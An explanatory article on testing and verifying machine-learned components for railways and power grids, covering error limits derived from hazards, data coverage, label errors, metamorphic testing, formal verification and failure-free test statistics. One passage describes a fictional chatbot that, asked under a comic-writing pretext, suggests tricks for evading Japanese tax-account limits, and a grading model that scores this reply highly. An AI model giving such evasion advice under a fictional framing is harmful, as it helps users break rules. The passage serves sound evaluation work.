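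A railway could test a similar requirement that the detector shall report an obstacle if a person is between the rails, in view and within 200 metres. But such tests depend on a second learned model, the image generator, to draw the person in the right place. In the driving tests, Mozumder and colleagues found that the generator without adaptation produced images with cars travelling in the wrong direction and a shifting camera angle.

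*SeFaR* (Mozumder, 2026) starts with images that satisfy a requirement and varies other features in realistic ways. In case studies, the method found faults and linked them to features unrelated to the requirement. For the train, such a test might show that the detector recognises people less reliably when there is graffiti on the wall behind them.

Partial specifications help less with the power plant's anomaly detector. Engineers can write rules for faults they know, such as a bearing running much hotter than its twin at the same load, but ordinary code can check those rules directly. The owner wants the learned component mainly for faults nobody has thought to list, and those are the hardest to write requirements for.

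### Requirements for each hazard

A railway that cannot define every correct output of an obstacle detector can instead limit the errors that lead to each hazard. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once every two years and always stops in time if the detector works. If the railway accepts one collision from a missed detection every 200 years, the detector can miss at most one person in 100. Suppose the railway also accepts one unnecessary emergency stop a month. If the detector processes 648,000 images a day and a single image could stop the train, it can wrongly report an obstacle in at most about one image in 19 million.

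A single accuracy figure cannot express both limits. The first limit is measured per person, not per image, so it is not equivalent to 99% accuracy on images. The detector could misread several images of someone and still trigger the brakes in time, or it could miss a crouching person in every image.

Deriving such limits for a real system is much harder than this arithmetic suggests. According to Habibullah and colleagues, one difficulty developers face is breaking requirements down into smaller ones. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* notes that a survey of ways to specify safety requirements for learned components did not specifically address how to derive those requirements from the safety objectives of the whole system.

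*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) starts with known weaknesses in cars' perception models, works out the hazards and attacks each could lead to, and assigns risk levels. One such attack is a misleading sticker on a vehicle. This method helps a team find hazards, but assigning a risk level does not set a permitted error rate.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) examines a learned pedestrian detector together with a programmed braking controller. Developers can express the safety requirements in a simulator, then look for the detection errors that cause the car to brake too late and concentrate on those.

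*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which set bounds on what a perception component may output in each state of the system, within a stated range of environments. For the train, a contract might allow the detector to report any distance from 280 to 310 metres when a person is 300 metres away. Engineers can then check the braking logic against the worst value, 310 metres, without defining a person in pixels. They still have to show that the detector's errors stay within those bounds. If the stated environments don't include fog, the contract doesn't apply in fog.

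## Training data in place of a design document

Limits on missed people and false stops define what the obstacle detector must achieve, but not how. In conventional development, the design document describes how. For the earlier reactor trip, which needs two of three pressure sensors to read high, the design might specify a voting module, and programmers write a few lines of code for it that compare the sensor readings. A reviewer can trace the requirement through the design to the code, or trace a line of code back to find out why it exists. If a line serves no requirement, either the line is a mistake or someone forgot to write the requirement down.

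Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run at least once. If every test uses normal pressure, the statement that commands the valve never runs, so statement coverage stays below 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests have produced, so full coverage requires both a trip and no trip. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. For example, with sensor 1 high and sensor 3 normal, raising sensor 2 from normal to high must cause a trip.

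A trained model has no such chain. Image-recognition models often have millions of parameters, and no single one controls whether the model recognises people who are lying down. The only explanation for why a parameter is 0.37 and not 0.41 is that it had that value when training ended.

Code coverage also doesn't show how thoroughly a model has been tested. The program that runs the model typically does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing a single photograph can execute nearly every line.

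### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017), an early system for testing neural networks, counted neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a small unit that combines the outputs of the previous layer, using the model's parameters as weights, and passes on a result. Testers choose a threshold t and calculate:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, so a neuron that no test activates is like a line of code that no test runs. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments on handwritten digits, the full test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

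Researchers soon proposed finer measures, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. One divides the range of a neuron's outputs in training into equal sections. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 and testers use five sections, test images that produce 1, 3 and 9 cover three of the five. Another measure counts outputs outside the training range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a family of measures modelled on MC/DC. One of these checks whether a change of sign in one neuron can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

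A faulty line of code can cause a failure only when it runs, so tests that never run it cannot expose the fault. But a neural network's errors rarely come from one neuron. A photograph of someone lying on the track might activate only neurons that photographs of standing people have already activated, and the model could still get it wrong. Meaningless noise might activate new neurons and raise the coverage score.

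Studies also found evidence against the measure. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found what its title states. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test images while rewarding higher neuron coverage. Higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural images and predictions skewed towards some classes.

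Researchers have nevertheless continued to work on these measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provided a tool for six of them and tried it on networks including TaxiNet, which helps steer taxiing aircraft. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) added a measure for whole layers. AIST still suggests neuron coverage as an optional check on whether testing is adequate. A team might use it to find neurons that never respond and ask why, but high coverage is a poor reason to accept an obstacle detector.

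### What an explanation gives a reviewer

Explanation methods are meant to show which parts of an input led to an output. For a photograph, the result is often a heat map of the most influential pixels. Such a map can expose a model that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. If a detector finds a maintenance worker and the map highlights only the orange vest, the developers know to test the detector on people in dark coats. AIST similarly suggests that developers analyse, where possible, the influence of inputs and the activity of neurons to find obvious errors in the data.

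A heat map covers only one image, though. Even if the heat maps for 50 photographs all highlight the person, a reviewer still doesn't know what the model will do with the next photograph. In conventional software, a reviewer who reads a "two of three sensors" rule knows what the program should do for every combination of readings.

A more thorough option AIST mentions is to study the trained model's parameters, work out a logical design from them, and write that design as an ordinary program the reviewer can read. This might work for a model that uses a handful of sensor readings, but for the obstacle detector, someone would again have to write rules about pixels.

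### Choosing the cases

AIST therefore has developers and reviewers inspect the data. Conventional testers have methods for choosing which combinations of conditions to test, and AIST's data design also applies these methods to the training data. AIST calls the chosen combinations "cases".

If there are only 10 or 20 possible combinations, developers can include them all. The obstacle detector has far more. Suppose the railway revises its list of attributes to add distance and a wider range of obstacles:

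| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloud, rain, snow, fog | 5 |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, night, tunnel | 4 |
| Track | Straight, curve, level crossing, station | 4 |
| Obstacle | Person upright, person lying, car, lorry, bicycle, animal, tree, rock | 8 |
| Distance | Five bands, from near to far | 5 |

There are 5 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 5 = 3,200 combinations, including impossible ones. As a later section explains, it takes 299 error-free results to support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the railway wanted that many test images of each combination, it would need 3,200 × 299 = 956,800 labelled images for testing alone.

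Pair-wise coverage reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in at least one case. There are 265 such pairs, such as fog with night, or night with a person lying down. Each case covers ten of them, because five attributes form ten pairs. Obstacle and distance alone have 8 × 5 = 40 pairs, and each case can include only one of these, so the railway needs at least 40 cases. If the values are combined carefully, 40 cases are enough to cover all 265 pairs. That requires 40 × 299 = 11,960 images, one-eightieth of the original number.

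The other 3,160 combinations go untested. The values also form 1,328 combinations of three, and 40 cases can include at most 400 of them. The test set might therefore have fog at night, people lying down at night and people lying down in fog, but nobody lying down in fog at night.

For conventional software this is often an acceptable risk, since many bugs depend on only one or two settings. The risk is harder to accept for a model that uses camera images, because fog, darkness and distance each make a person harder to see, and a model that copes with any two of them may fail with all three.

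Under AIST's guideline, the most important risk factors should normally have pair-wise coverage at level 2. At level 3, developers decide for each risk whether to cover pairs, triples or more. The railway could test both kinds of person in every combination of weather, light and distance, which takes 2 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 200 cases and 59,800 images. It could use pair-wise coverage for trees and rocks.

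### Filling the cases

The images collected for a case such as "fog at night" could all come from one evening at one station, which would make them less useful. For coverage, AIST therefore also wants the data for each case to vary in ways the case does not specify, such as date and location.

AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) uses a fictional driving product to show how awkward this is in practice. The product's developers compared 13 public datasets. Only two recorded the weather, and only one of those also had the boxes around objects that the product needed. That dataset had 100,000 images but did not record where pedestrians were standing, so the developers labelled 10,000 images by hand and left the rest for later. The dataset's training images also contained 713,211 labelled cars but only 136 trains.

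For a smaller sample of about 2,000 images, the developers listed seven attributes, which gave 54,000 combinations of values. They then looked at pairs of values instead. The guide gives the number of pairs as 542, but its own list yields 492. Counting the images for each pair showed gaps that the overall total would not have shown. For lighting and traffic signal, 626 images had normal light and no signal, four had bright light and a red signal, and none had bright light and a yellow signal.

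The developers then set a threshold of 100 images for each risky case, but did not derive the number. If a case had too few, such as a wet windscreen, they proposed adding frames from the same video, taken one second before and one second after. This raises the count, but three frames of the same wet windscreen provide much less evidence than three separate drives in the rain. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government initiative, warns against this kind of padding. It lists similarity as a quality characteristic because too many near-duplicates can make a model worse at handling new inputs.

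The guide's treatment of impossible cases is more worrying. Its developers ruled out a pedestrian on a motorway, then found that about two images in the sample showed one. The guide allows them to exclude such images from the dataset, or to investigate the source of the error if there are only a few. Some may be mislabelled, but people do walk onto motorways after a breakdown, and deleting the images would remove both a dangerous case and the evidence that the analysis was wrong. If a railway finds an image of a case it ruled out as impossible, it should recheck its list.

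### Natural frequencies and rare cases

AIST's uniformity requirement favours data in natural proportions, which conflicts with having enough rare cases. If an event happens once in a million images and developers want 100 examples at its natural frequency, they need 100 million images. The suburban train is a more extreme case. If it meets a person on the track once every two years, its camera produces about 473 million images for each encounter.

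AIST resolves the conflict according to the component's purpose. Tokyo has snow on only one or two days a year, but a car that drives there must still recognise traffic lights in snow, so its developers may include far more snow in the training data than is natural. A Tokyo shop forecasting sales should probably not do this, since a model trained on so much snow may do worse on all the other days.

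The train's developers need many more images of people than footage from the track would provide, but a model trained mostly on obstacles might report them too readily and stop the train unnecessarily. AIST accepts that training and testing may need different mixes of data. The railway could test for missed people on a set with many rare cases, and for false stops on ordinary footage, with obstacles as rare as they are in service.

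Rates from a test set full of rare cases do not apply directly to service, but developers can convert them:

expected miss rate = sum of (share of encounters × miss rate) over all conditions

Suppose the detector misses 5% of obstacles in snow and 1% otherwise. A test set with half its obstacles in snow gives a miss rate of 3%. If only 1% of real obstacles appear in snow, the expected miss rate in service is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.04%. The railway should still check the 5% miss rate in snow against a separate target.

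The power plant's anomaly detector has the same difficulty with normal operation. A plant that starts up from cold only three times a year will have few start-ups in its data, and the detector may raise an alert at each one. The developers would have to add data from older start-ups or switch the detector off during start-up.

### Labels, sources and age

Adequacy concerns the individual records. For labels, AIST calls for a written policy that settles doubtful cases before labelling begins. Someone has to decide whether to label a person half hidden behind a signal box, and how many pixels a distant figure must occupy to be labelled. If labellers decide differently, the model learns from contradictory examples, and inconsistent labels in the test set may cause correct answers to be scored as wrong, a problem the next section discusses.

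The policy must also specify which odd records to remove. A sudden jump in a bearing's temperature may come from a loose connector or from a bearing that is starting to fail. AISI's data collection procedure includes removing out-of-range values, which is sensible for most purposes, but testing an anomaly detector requires some of these values. Keeping readings from a stuck sensor that repeats the same value for weeks is also a mistake, because the model may learn that value as normal. Before training, a plant could check for such sensor faults using the list AISI reproduces from the standard ISO 8000-210.

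Someone may also have tampered with the data. AIST knows of no general method for detecting this before training, and tests will not reveal it if the test data contain the same tampering. Developers may therefore have to rely on provenance, the record of where data came from and what people have done to them. AISI has buyers ask whether the source is reliable, what restrictions apply, and whether the dataset contains synthetic images not marked as such.

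Recent images match the line as it is now, but a railway that discards everything older than two years may lose most of its images of snow. AIST asks developers to set a policy on the age of training data in advance or during the trial phase. A later section covers how data age once the system is in service.

### What developers record

The third edition of AIST's guideline makes these demands at each level, in shortened form:

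| Quality | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data design (A-2) | Cases for the main risk factors and their combinations | Pair-wise coverage for the most important risk factors | A reasoned standard of coverage for the use and the risk |
| Coverage (B-1) | Steps to prevent bias, a check that each case has enough data, and any loosening of the standard | Rough frequency of each case, and a check for bias in attributes the case leaves open | A measure of how well the data cover each case |
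| Uniformity (B-2) | S1: a check that risky cases have enough data | S2: a planned amount for each case, based on its estimated frequency | No further level |
| Adequacy (B-3) | Suitable sources and dates, a labelling policy, and rules for removing outliers | Acceptable variation in labels, decisions on doubtful ones, and quality terms for bought data | Risk analyses of label design and contamination, and checks on outsourced work |

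At level 1, a team that cannot find enough data for a case may loosen the standard if it records what the tests of the whole system must check instead. For example, a railway with no photographs of a person lying on a foggy track would have to stage that situation with a dummy.

With records like these, a reviewer can trace a hazard to an attribute, then to a case, then to the images in that case and the source and label of each image. This can replace part of the design review. For example, it can reveal that nobody supplied images of people lying on the track at night. But the records only cover what went into training, so the reviewer can't use them to tell whether the model learned to recognise those people.

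International standards cover how to manage this work. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality (ISO/IEC, 2024) sets requirements for each stage in the life of a dataset, from its purpose and specification through acquisition, preprocessing and augmentation to disposal. It also covers staff competence, documentation and audits. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in May 2025. Part 4 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives guidance on labelling and on learning without labels, so it is useful for the anomaly detector.

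AISI's guidebook, last updated in May 2026, turns these standards into procedures and questions for project teams. It calls for teams to write a data specification with reference to part 3 and to set a required quality level for each kind of data. It also distinguishes balance (the proportions of different categories) from representativeness (how well the data match real conditions). The guidebook is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee conformity with the standards. It recommends particular care in high-risk uses but has no equivalent of AIST's levels, so a railway would need both the guidebook and those levels.

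AIST asks for sufficient data and AISI for enough samples in each category, but neither says how many photographs of a person lying on the track at night are enough. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259 does not define metrics. The railway has to work out the number itself, starting from the rate of missed detections it can accept.

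## Testing when the correct answer is uncertain

Testers of the reactor trip can look up the right answer in the specification. A railway can count missed detections only if somebody knows what each photograph shows, no matter how many photographs it collects. Software engineers call the lack of such a reference the test oracle problem.

The problem of testing software when the correct answer is uncertain is older than machine learning. People write programs to calculate the stresses in a bridge because they can't easily work out the answers themselves, so they have little to check the outputs against. AIST gives numerical programs and compilers as earlier examples. The problem is much more common with learned components, and ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) calls it the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

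The correct answer can be uncertain for different reasons. Two people labelling images for the obstacle detector may disagree about whether a dark shape beside the rail is a person. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can't be checked until tomorrow, and the forecast itself can change demand. If the operator sees a high forecast and pays factories to use less, demand stays low and a good forecast looks wrong. Similarly, once staff replace a bearing after an alert from the anomaly detector, they can't find out how long the bearing would have lasted. When a model advises a control room, several actions may be acceptable.

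### What "correct" means in the standards

In conventional testing, a single wrong output is a defect to fix. ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which defines quality characteristics for AI systems, allows for some errors. It keeps the usual definition of functional correctness, the degree to which a product gives correct results with the needed precision, but adds a note that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". It therefore calls for careful measurement of both correct and incorrect results. The acceptable error rate has to come from the hazard analysis.

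Borg (2020), in *The AIQ Meta-Testbed*, avoids the word "bug" for a misclassification, since any learned component will sometimes be wrong about a new input. He calls it a "snag", which may come from a bug in the code or from a "dug", meaning inadequate training data. The distinction matters when a team investigates an error, because fixing the code won't correct inadequate training data. AIST also warns that training can hide a bug in the training program, so that the tests look normal even though the model is worse than it should be.

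A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in preparation. National standards bodies voted on a draft until March 2026. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European version of that draft, keeps the definition and the note, and its main additions concern AI services and environmental sustainability. By September 2026, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, listed a final draft as the coming replacement for the 2023 edition.

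ISO still lists its earlier guidance on testing AI, TR 29119-11, as published, but the draft of 25059 refers readers to a newer series, ISO/IEC 42119. The overview, TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in November 2025, applies the general software testing standards to AI, with tests selected according to risk. The final draft before publication also includes tests specifically for data and for models, and names companion documents on verification, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and systems that generate text.

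### Human labels and their errors

Image recognition systems are usually tested against labels assigned by people. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag labels that looked doubtful in ten widely used test sets, then had people check them. The team estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

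Later work found the same problem among the errors of much better models. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) reviewed all the remaining supposed mistakes by a few top models on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per image, and found that nearly half were not mistakes.

Such errors can make a safety target impossible to check. Suppose the railway's detector really misses 0.5% of people, but 3% of the test images labelled "person" show an empty track. If the detector correctly reports those as clear, the test counts them as misses:

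measured miss rate = 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 100% ≈ 3.5%

The detector would fail a 1% limit that it actually meets, and even a perfect detector would score 3%. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the labeller overlooks a person and marks the track as clear, a detector that also overlooks the person is scored as correct.

To reduce such errors, AIST asks for a consistent standard among labellers or a double check. Developers can have two people label the same images and compare the results, but the plain percentage of agreement is misleading when obstacles are rare. Suppose each labeller marks 20 of 1,000 images as showing an obstacle, and they agree on only ten of those. They also agree that 970 images are clear, so their overall agreement is 98%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

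kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.49 is a clear sign that the labelling policy needs improvement.

Agreement between labelers still doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two careful people can both miss someone in dark clothes at night because the person is barely visible in the photograph. For a safety test, the railway could stage the scene with a dummy at a known position and take the label from the record of where it was placed.

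### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks the relation between a model's outputs for two related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. If a model detects an obstacle on the track in a photograph, it should also detect one in the mirror image. The invariants described earlier, such as that adding light rain shouldn't change the answer, are metamorphic relations that require the outputs to be equal. Other relations specify the direction in which the output may change. If the wind speed in a forecasting model's input rises within a turbine's normal working range, the wind farm's predicted power output shouldn't fall. AIST describes metamorphic testing as a standard method for learned components.

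The method's main advantage is that it works on unlabelled data, which a railway has in large quantities. Suppose the team runs the detector on 10,000 ordinary frames and their mirror images, and the answers differ for 60 pairs. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so the detector has made at least 60 errors in 20,000 answers, a minimum error rate of 0.3%. The team also has 60 pairs of images worth examining.

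The test does not show whether the detector was right about the other 9,940 pairs. A detector that misses a crouching person will probably also miss that person in the mirrored image, and the pair will pass. Metamorphic tests can therefore show that a detector is bad, but passing them is weak evidence that it is good.

The relation itself may also be wrong. On a double-track line where trains keep left, the neighbouring track is always on the right, and a detector may reasonably have learned this. In a mirrored image, it may confuse the two tracks and report a person on the wrong one. The test then records a failure that could never occur on that line.

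### Checking against a physical model

Power engineers often have a better oracle, the power-flow solver. This conventional software uses the laws of electricity to calculate the flow on each line from generation, demand and the properties of the grid. Solvers are accurate but can be slow when an operator wants to compare thousands of possibilities, so developers train models to give similar answers faster. They can then check a sample of the models' answers against the solver.

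The solver also helps when there is no single right action. Suppose three identical lines connect power stations A and B and a town C in a triangle. The town needs 90 MW, and each line can carry 50 MW. If losses are ignored, two-thirds of the power from A takes the direct line to C and one-third goes round through B, and the same applies to power from B in reverse:

flow on line A–C = ⅔ × output of A + ⅓ × output of B

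| Proposed output of A | Proposed output of B | Flow on line A–C | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW | No, overloaded |
| 60 MW | 30 MW | 50 MW | Yes, at the limit |
| 45 MW | 45 MW | 45 MW | Yes |

A tester can calculate the consequences of the model's proposal and reject it if they break a limit, without knowing which proposal the model should have made.

Solvers depend on their input data. If the records showed line A–B as connected when a maintenance crew had switched it off, the solver would still approve the second proposal, even though all 60 MW from A would have to travel on the direct line and would overload it. If a model was trained on the solver's results, its agreement with the solver shows how well it imitates the solver, including any mistakes, so a fair test also needs measurements from the real grid.

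### Simulation

A simulator can put a person anywhere on the track, so a railway can test repeatedly how a train responds without endangering anyone. The labels are perfect because the program sets the person's position. The simulator can also follow events over time, showing whether a detection half a second late still leaves enough room to stop. Simulation suits AIST's top level for correctness, which calls for tests of the whole system with a focus on risky cases.

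Simulator tests are weaker evidence when the simulated images differ from real ones. If the simulator draws rain as thin grey streaks, the detector may pass every wet-weather test and then fail when real drops smear the windscreen. Testers can check for this by filming a dummy on a closed track in several conditions, rebuilding the same scenes in the simulator and comparing the miss rates. If the detector misses 1% of the simulated dummies and 6% of the real ones in rain, the railway should not use the simulated rain results as evidence of safety.

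Testers can evaluate a model that recommends timetable changes by simulating each recommendation and adding up the delays. They have to decide what to count, because a model judged only on total delay may score very well by skipping the same quiet station all evening.

### Language models as judges

An inspection model can word a report in many acceptable ways, and experts have time to read only some of them. Developers therefore increasingly use another language model to grade the reports.

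AIQMI's *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a collection of cases from a Japanese initiative on AI quality management, gives a worked example of a fictional chatbot that answers questions about NISA, Japan's tax-free investment accounts. A user who claims to be writing a comic asks how a character might try to get round the limit by opening several accounts, and the chatbot suggests tricks such as changing the spelling of a name. The judge gave this reply full marks when the developer asked it to score relevance to the question. The developer then added the NISA rules to the judge's instructions, along with a warning that the chatbot must not suggest forbidden conduct even in fiction, and the judge gave the same reply zero.

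The generic instruction failed because a reply can be relevant but unacceptable. A judge that reads only the text of inspection reports could fail in the same way. It could accept "Light surface rust, no action needed" as a report on an insulator because it can't check the photograph, which shows a crack.

Writing better instructions is also difficult. AIQMI notes that experts' criteria change as they mark examples, because they notice what matters only when they see it go wrong. It recommends that experts write down their criteria and keep revising them, and that developers check the judge against a few hundred replies marked by people. A judge that takes ten seconds per reply can mark at most 8,640 replies a day, so a busy service may need simple rules to decide which replies the judge should see.

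AIQMI also suggests giving the judge's criteria to the chatbot as instructions, and in the example this produced a much better reply. But if the criteria omit something, both the chatbot and the judge will miss it. A plant that does this should keep some examples graded by experts who did not use those criteria.

### Inputs that no test set contains

All these methods check particular inputs, but in service the detector will receive photographs that nobody tested. AIST covers these under stability and describes two ways they can cause errors. The photograph may be very different from the training data, or a difference too small to matter to a person, such as one caused by dirt on the lens, may change the output.

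The third edition sets these requirements for correctness and stability:

| Quality | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (C-1) | A test set designed for coverage, and a decision before validation on how to handle wrong outputs | Pass criteria set before validation, and tests on additional data | Tests of the whole system, especially in risky cases |
| Stability (C-2) | A record of the methods used against overfitting | Results on data with small amounts of added noise | A formal guarantee of some stability outside the datasets |

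Overfitting means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

Some tests of unexpected inputs don't need a known correct answer. The railway can send the detector a black frame, a corrupted file or random data and check that the program doesn't crash or freeze. For noise tests, developers take labelled images, add small random changes and keep the old labels. These tests give a reasonable idea of how well the detector works on grainy images.

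Adversarial tests look for the worst change instead of a random one. A program calculates which adjustment to each pixel would push the model towards a wrong answer, and makes that adjustment within a set limit. Networks that cope well with random noise can fail such a test, sometimes after a change that people can't see. If the search finds no change that causes an error, a better search might still find one.

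### What a formal guarantee proves

Formal verification replaces the search with a mathematical proof that the model gives the same answer for an image x and every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a limit ε. AIST uses the term "maximum safe radius" for the distance from x to the nearest image that changes the answer.

A toy network with one input x, between −1 and 1, shows how this works and why it takes a lot of computation. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method calculates each neuron's range separately. Each can reach 1, so this method proves only that the sum can't exceed 2. An exact method considers which neurons can be active together. The first is active only when x is positive and the second only when x is negative, so the output never exceeds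 1, which proves the claim.

Two neurons have at most four combinations of active and inactive, while 50 have up to 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. Exact tools avoid checking most of them, but the work still grows very quickly. Faster tools calculate bounds that are always valid but often too loose, like the 2 in the example. According to its documentation, α,β-CROWN, a leading tool of this kind, can handle convolutional networks, a common type for images, with millions of parameters. Whether it can complete a particular proof also depends on the network's structure and the size of ε.

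Another method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of each image and combines the answers, which can give a statistical guarantee. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the model less accurate. The method is also slow. If the train processed ten images a second and needed 1,000 copies of each, its computer would have to run the model 10,000 times a second.

A successful proof shows that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the detector misses a person in the original photograph, it will also miss them in every altered version the proof covers. The proof covers only images close to that photograph, and snow, a new camera angle or a large raindrop changes many pixels by far more than a typical ε. Recognising that an image is unlike anything tested is a separate task for the system in service. The proof also applies only to the exact version of the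 model that was verified. Developers often compress a model to fit a small on-board computer, which can alter its calculations. At level 3, AIST asks for testing or formal verification in the actual operating environment.

AIST requires level 3 from AISL 1 upwards, so both the obstacle detector and the anomaly detector need a formal guarantee. But the same edition describes the methods for this as still at the research stage, and it doesn't specify how large a change the guarantee must cover. A supplier could therefore comply with a proof that covers only changes far too small to matter on a real line. To prevent this, a buyer should specify in the contract the size of change the proof must cover (ε) and the share of test images for which it must succeed.

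### Proofs for power-system models

Formal verification suits the grid much better than it suits railway images, because engineers can describe the grid's inputs as numeric ranges. For example, they can specify that demand at every point lies between 60% and 100% of its maximum, whereas nobody can describe "all photographs of this railway" as a range for each pixel. The limits on lines and generators are also numbers, so a proof can cover every input in the stated range and establish that the outputs stay within a real safety limit.

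Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis introduced this approach to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019). They studied networks that classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe, for example by whether it would survive the loss of any one component. They translated each network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and used those variables to record whether each neuron is active. A solver can then find ranges of inputs that the network always classifies as safe, or an input where a slight change reverses the classification. They demonstrated the method on test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect).

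In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), the same two researchers, with Qu and Low, studied neural networks that set each generator's output. They calculated the worst violation of grid limits that these networks could cause on systems of up to 300 buses. In some cases it was about ten times as large as the worst violation found by testing samples.

That work used a simplified, linear version of the power-flow equations. The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear, and *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that including them often makes the exact problem intractable. Exact methods are therefore usually limited to moderately sized networks with linear constraints, and are applied after training. The paper instead uses CROWN to calculate certified bounds on the violations, and includes the worst case in training so that the network learns to reduce it. If the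 bound lies within the operating limits, every output in the stated range is safe. If it lies slightly outside, the operator still knows how bad a violation could be.

Changes to the grid's layout add another difficulty, because a proof for one arrangement of lines may not hold after an operator switches a line off. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains a single function to assess stability across many layouts. Formal proof becomes much harder as the system grows, so the method uses rigorous proof for small systems and checks medium-sized ones with samples. Because the function uses the same rules and networks for every system, the paper considers it "almost assured" to be valid on medium-sized systems if it passes enough of both checks. This is an argument from similarity, and the tenfold gap in the 2020 study gives a grid operator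 good reason not to accept it as proof.

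## How much failure-free testing can show

When nobody can prove that a model is safe, developers have to infer its failure rate from tests. Suppose a railway repeatedly drives a train towards a dummy on a closed track, and the obstacle detector stops the train every time. If the detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100, the railway needs to know how many runs without a miss would support the claim that it meets this limit.

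### The basic calculation

If the detector misses the dummy with probability p on each run, and one run has no bearing on the next, the chance of n runs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The railway picks n so that a detector right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 the answer is just over 298, which means 299 runs. A plan that tolerates one miss needs more runs, because it has to use the chance of at most one miss:

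(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Allowing one miss raises the number of runs needed by nearly 60%, from 299 to 473. The railway has to decide how many misses to allow before it starts testing. If it plans 299 runs but continues to 473 after a miss, a detector that misses exactly one dummy in 100 gets two chances to pass and has about a 7.6% chance of passing overall.

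Passing at 95% confidence means that an inadequate system would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It doesn't mean that the detector has a 95% probability of being good enough. A good detector can also easily fail the test. One that misses only one dummy in 200 has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a miss. A supplier who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a detector that misses no more than about one dummy in 5,800.

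For a function that runs all the time, testers count hours instead. The chance of no failure in t hours, at a rate of λ failures per hour, is e^(−λt), so:

t = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Testers need about 300 million hours without a failure to support a failure rate below one per 100 million hours, the upper limit for SIL 4. One unit running day and night would take about 34,000 years to complete those hours.

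### The classic argument about very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA about aircraft computers whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 running together. To meet the limit at ten inputs a second, the rate of the train's camera, the software could fail on no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs.

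The first of two shortcuts they considered was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from an experimental program, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. So testing can't confirm the calculation's assumption that the versions fail independently.

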